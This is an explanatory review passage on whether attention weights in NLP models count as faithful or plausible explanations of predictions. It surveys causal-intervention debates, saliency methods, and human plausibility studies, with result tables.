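Nearly all the tests so far checked whether attention weights identify what drove a model's prediction. Several papers debate whether this is the right standard, whether attention could ever meet it, and whether it needs to when other methods exist. Researchers have also tested a looser standard, that people should find the weights convincing.

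### Which kind of explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that researchers use the word "explanation" in more than one sense. In the looser sense, an explanation is a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of how a model decided. People explain their own past actions in much the same way, with a story that fits the action but may not match what happened in the brain. If a heat-map is an explanation of this kind, finding a second heat-map that fits the same prediction doesn't refute it. Testing it would require asking people what they think of it, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

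In the stricter sense, an explanation lets people understand how the model gets from its inputs to its output. Jain and Wallace had this sense in mind, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternative weights are a real problem under it.

They also defend a more modest claim, that attention makes a model partly transparent because it lets us inspect one step of the calculation. This is true of the weights themselves, which are the numbers by which the model multiplies its hidden states. But a heat-map assigns those weights to words, and when the encoder has mixed context into the hidden states, inspecting the weights is not enough to justify assigning them this way.

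Even if a paper uses the looser definition, readers will probably take a heat-map beside a prediction as an account of how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily, and they want researchers to state in every paper whether they are testing plausibility or faithfulness.

They object just as strongly to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies the model's process, so researchers will always be able to find an input on which the two differ. They think we learn little from papers that keep finding such counterexamples, and that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" that probably no one will ever find. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of inputs, and decide whether it is faithful enough to be useful.

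The experiments on attention fit this proposal well. When Jain and Wallace's diabetes model predicted diabetes, its attention weights could hardly change without changing the output. When it did not predict diabetes, the weights could change freely, and a single verdict on the model would hide this difference.

However, any grade of faithfulness would have to distinguish a heat-map that is incomplete, because it marks only one of two decisive words, from one that is misleading, because it marks an irrelevant word. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about simplification implies only that incompleteness is unavoidable. They leave the exact criteria to future work.

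### Can one change the weights and nothing else?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, reject attention as a causal explanation on grounds of principle. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. We find this out by intervening on the supposed cause and observing the effect. The intervention must be "surgical", leaving the other relevant variables fixed.

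Grimsley and colleagues agree that Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, were trying to do this, but deny that it is possible. The attention layer receives the result of a long chain of earlier calculations, the weights have no steady relationship with the input words, and training adjusts all the model's parts together. They conclude that causal explanations based on attention must fail in any neural model of this kind.

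This does not fit what Jain and Wallace did, since they held the hidden states fixed and replaced only the weights. The context vector and the prediction did change, but the weights have their effect through both, so holding both fixed would hide any effect.

Grimsley and colleagues themselves give an example of a system that allows surgery, in which A influences B and C, and B also influences C. The classifier has the same structure, with the hidden states as A, the weights as B and the prediction as C.

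Joint training explains why the model normally produces certain weights, but the question here is what the classifier would do with others. Grimsley and colleagues also object that a predicted class doesn't change smoothly as the weights change, but Jain and Wallace measured the probability behind the class, which does.

Two parts of the argument still hold. The first is that nobody can change one attention weight alone, because the weights must sum to 1. In "a dull film", suppose "film" loses 0.2 of its 0.24. If "dull" gains it, the classifier's score falls by 0.64, but if "a" gains it, the score falls by only 0.02. The effect of attending less to "film" is therefore undefined until one specifies where the attention goes instead. Serrano and Smith shared it among the other words in proportion to their existing weights, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one.

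The other part concerns the words. Changing an attention weight tests the effect of the hidden state at that position, while a causal claim about the word there requires an intervention on the word itself, such as deleting it. Both interventions are possible, so the problem is inferring one claim from the other.

Transformers look like a harder case because the attention weights in an early layer can affect the output only through several other variables. Grimsley and colleagues' second example has this structure, and they say that it resists surgery because one can't hold all the intermediate variables fixed and still see an effect. But by this standard, a drug that works through a chain of reactions in the body could not be a cause of recovery either.

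In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used mediation analysis, a method borrowed from medicine, to deal with such chains. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin affects their recovery. Mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest of the drug's effect.

Vig and colleagues applied this to gender bias in language models, mainly GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the ratio rises to 13.1. To find how much of the rise passes through one part of the model, they keep the original prompt, give that part the value it would have had with the changed prompt, and recompute the ratio. When the part is an attention head, they change its attention weights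 and let the later layers respond as they normally would.

They found that much of the effect was concentrated in a small part of the network. They also note that a model can process the same sentence with and without an intervention, which is an advantage over drug trials, where a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. This is a strong reply to the claim that neural networks don't allow such tests.

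Activation patching often replaces a head's whole output rather than only its attention weights, as in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). The output also depends on the value vectors, so an effect found this way shows that the head matters but not that its attention weights do.

Grimsley and colleagues are right that attention weights alone are not a causal explanation, because a heat-map doesn't show a reader what changing the weights would do. An experimenter can find out by changing them.

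They recommend that researchers look for explanations that are not causal. Their examples include mathematical explanations, such as the proof that nobody can cross all the bridges of Königsberg exactly once. They do not give one for an attention model. They also admit that most of these accounts need separate premises that people can grasp, and that deep networks rarely offer them.

Some results about attention do have this form, such as Ran-Milo's theorem on attention sinks. That theorem explains how attention behaves, but it doesn't make a heat-map an explanation of a prediction.

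### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova observe that papers on attention seldom say who needs the explanation. The implied user is usually a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. For that user and goal, Bastings and Filippova consider it "impossible" to argue for attention.

Saliency methods, such as gradients, relevance propagation and removing words, exist for this purpose. They usually account for the whole calculation from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one point in the middle. Convenience is also a weak argument for attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers test attention against gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

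They concede that the alternatives have several weaknesses, and they endorse no particular method. Gradients can be close to zero in a well-trained model even for words that matter. Integrated Gradients deals with this, but the user has to choose a blank input as its starting point. Some saliency methods have given unintuitive results or broken rules that a sound method should follow.

They say the most basic limit is that a list of word scores is an explanation only "in a very narrow sense". For example, it can't show that "not" reverses the meaning of "dull". Jacovi and Goldberg link all heat-maps to the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, though they don't necessarily endorse it.

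Bastings and Filippova's advice is sound for the BiLSTM classifiers they mostly discuss. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiments, flipping a recurrent model's decision took far fewer removals when words were ranked by Integrated Gradients than when they were ranked by attention. But "impossible" is too strong for current language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues got better results from average attention than from Integrated Gradients on all three datasets. A method can follow the whole calculation and still rank the words badly, so developers have to test the candidate methods on the model they want to explain.

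Bibal and colleagues reply that the model learns attention anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations, and that the debate has already led to improvements. Reusing the weights, however, saves only a little computation. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, favor staying with attention because developers can train it to highlight words that people find sensible, which they can't do with explanations computed after training. Whether this is an advantage depends on what the highlights are used for.

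### Do people find the weights convincing?

For attention to be a plausible explanation, the large weights should at least fall on words a reader would consider relevant. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how much attention their LSTMs gave to punctuation. The table gives the percentages for these models and for the diversity LSTM, which they trained to have less similar hidden states.

| Dataset | Punctuation among the tokens | Attention on punctuation, ordinary LSTM | Attention on punctuation, diversity LSTM |
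| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp reviews | 11.0 | 28.6 | 3.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 10.5 | 34.0 | 13.8 |
| Quora question pairs | 11.6 | 23.0 | 3.4 |

The ordinary LSTM gave punctuation two to three times the attention that uniform weights would give it. Diversity training corrected this on two of the datasets, though on Amazon punctuation still got more than the uniform share. The diversity LSTM also gave about 49% more attention to adjectives in the four sentiment datasets.

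Heavy weights on punctuation make a heat-map implausible but not necessarily unfaithful. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the hidden states summarise the surrounding text. If the state at a full stop summarises the sentence, it may be useful for the model's prediction. The heat-map then correctly shows where the information came from, although a reader learns nothing about the review from seeing a highlighted full stop.

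They then asked fifteen computer science graduates from their own institutions to compare the two models' heat-maps. Three graduates saw each of 200 texts per dataset, along with both predictions and both heat-maps, and their majority vote decided which heat-map explained the prediction better. They also judged which heat-map was more complete (marked all the necessary words) and which was more correct (marked only important words). The table shows how often they preferred the diversity LSTM, in per cent.

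| Dataset | Overall | Completeness | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 72.3 | 64.9 | 89.5 |
| SNLI | 62.2 | 67.7 | 61.1 |
| Quora question pairs | 88.4 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| bAbI, task 1 | 99.0 | 95.8 | 99.0 |

The preference is clear but only relative, because the annotators did not rate either heat-map on its own. A heat-map can be better than one that highlights commas without being good. The annotators also couldn't know how the models had reached their predictions, so "explained better" can only mean that the highlighted words looked like better reasons.

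Comparing attention with words that people have marked in advance avoids the problem of relative judgements. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025; first published in 2021) did this for natural language inference with a BiLSTM model. It used e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justify each label, about 18% of all words. The test covered only pairs in which one sentence follows from the other.

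They also built a simple rule that ignores the model's attention and scores each word by its similarity to the words in the other sentence, leaving out very common words. The rule's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with the human highlights. They then used a cut-off of 0.5 to turn the rule's scores into yes-or-no labels. Measured against these labels, the human highlights scored 0.63 and the model's attention scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The attention was scattered, with much of it on determiners and punctuation, and they judged it only loosely related to a plausible explanation.

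Two features of the dataset complicate this result. The annotators were told to leave out words that appear in both sentences, although a reader might well accept such words as a reason. SNLI also has accidental patterns, such as more words about animals and the outdoors in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. If a model relied on these patterns, a faithful heat-map would show that and so look implausible.

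In the later paper, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues tested BiLSTMs with one, three and five layers on e-SNLI and two classification datasets. More layers made attention less plausible, even as performance improved. They also tried three kinds of extra training: penalising spread-out weights, rewarding agreement with human highlights, and rewarding agreement with a rule based on parts of speech. Each helped to some extent, but none removed the effect of depth. Contextualisation thus seems to damage plausibility as well as faithfulness, which fits Tutek and Šnajder's finding that shuffling the weights matters less in deeper encoders. After preliminary experiments with models like BERT, Nguyen and colleagues saw little prospect of identifying any single layer or head with plausible weights.

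A strong penalty on spread-out weights could also leave attention on too few words. In one e-SNLI pair about two children lying on a rug, it left attention on only "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other.

Other studies are more favourable. Bibal and colleagues report that Sen and colleagues (2020) asked people to highlight the important words for a classification task, and that the attention of bidirectional recurrent models matched these highlights fairly well, especially where people agreed with one another. Vashishth and colleagues had judges decide whether the three words with the most attention were relevant in 200 samples, and the judges agreed with each other very closely. Bibal and colleagues take this as a sign that these words can form a plausible explanation, though agreement between judges would not show this by itself.

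Sood and colleagues (2020) compared models' attention with people's eye movements during reading. The two were more alike on easier tasks. LSTMs and convolutional networks performed worse when their attention differed more from people's, but XLNet, a transformer, did not.

The physician's verdict on Mullenbach and colleagues' medical codes was also less favourable to attention than their conclusion suggests. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot point out that the physician rated the snippets chosen by word similarity as more informative than those chosen by attention. Together, these studies suggest that attention often picks sensible words when a few words determine the answer, but that a simple rule may do as well without using attention.

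### Training attention to match human reasons

If ordinary attention isn't plausible enough, researchers can train it on human highlights. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) did this in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* for a model that predicts how one person or thing in a sentence feels about or affects another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the word "hurt" reveals the relation. They added a penalty to the training objective that grows as the attention weights depart from the words annotators had marked. This improved the model's performance by 4 to 8 points.

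On MPQA, one of the two datasets, crowd workers compared the heat-maps before and after this training. In about 700 judgements, they considered the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the ordinary attention 87.9%. They preferred the trained version in 34.7% of cases and the ordinary one in 18.0%, and the rest were draws.

To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues found the word whose replacement by an unknown-word symbol most reduced the model's confidence. They then ranked the words by attention and measured how many a person would have to check to reach that word, and what share of the total attention was on the words ranked above it. That share would be about 0.5 if the weights were unrelated to influence. The figures for GFBF, the other dataset, are for correct predictions.

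| Model | Words to check | Attention on higher-ranked words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GFBF, ordinary attention | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| GFBF, trained attention | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| MPQA, trained attention | 16.98 | 0.69 |

On GFBF, ordinary attention was worse than chance at finding the most influential word. Training it on human highlights corrected this, and most of the improvement came from just 100 sets of highlights. On MPQA, the trained attention that people preferred was still worse than chance.

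Zhong and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the highlights. Those in GFBF average fewer than two words, while those in MPQA are longer and include words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". This is reasonable, but they did not test it by shortening the MPQA highlights. The results still show that the same training can produce plausible attention with or without making it faithful, and that people could not tell from the heat-maps which had happened.

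This matters most in audits for bias. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models on gender-biased data and penalised attention on pronouns and similar words. The models kept using those words, but the heat-maps no longer highlighted them, and people wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased.

### Where an unfaithful heat-map can still help

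Some uses of attention require no claim about why the model made its prediction. Bastings and Filippova mention a study by Strout and colleagues (2019), in which people finished a task faster with attention trained on human highlights than with ordinary or random attention. A clinician looking for the relevant paragraph of a long discharge summary could benefit in the same way. Tests of this use should measure how quickly and accurately people work with the highlights, and the software should present them as passages worth reading, not as the model's reasons.

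Researchers also use attention weights to describe a component after establishing by other means that it matters. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) measured the causal effect of each attention head in the language model GPT-J, using prompts with several worked examples of a task. It then examined the weights of the ten heads with the largest effects and found that these heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples.

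That pattern resembled the behaviour of induction heads, a known type of head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and attends to what came next. But when the experimenters tried other texts with repeated words, not all of the heads behaved like induction heads. The weights gave them a good first description of what the heads do, but they needed further experiments to find where it was wrong.
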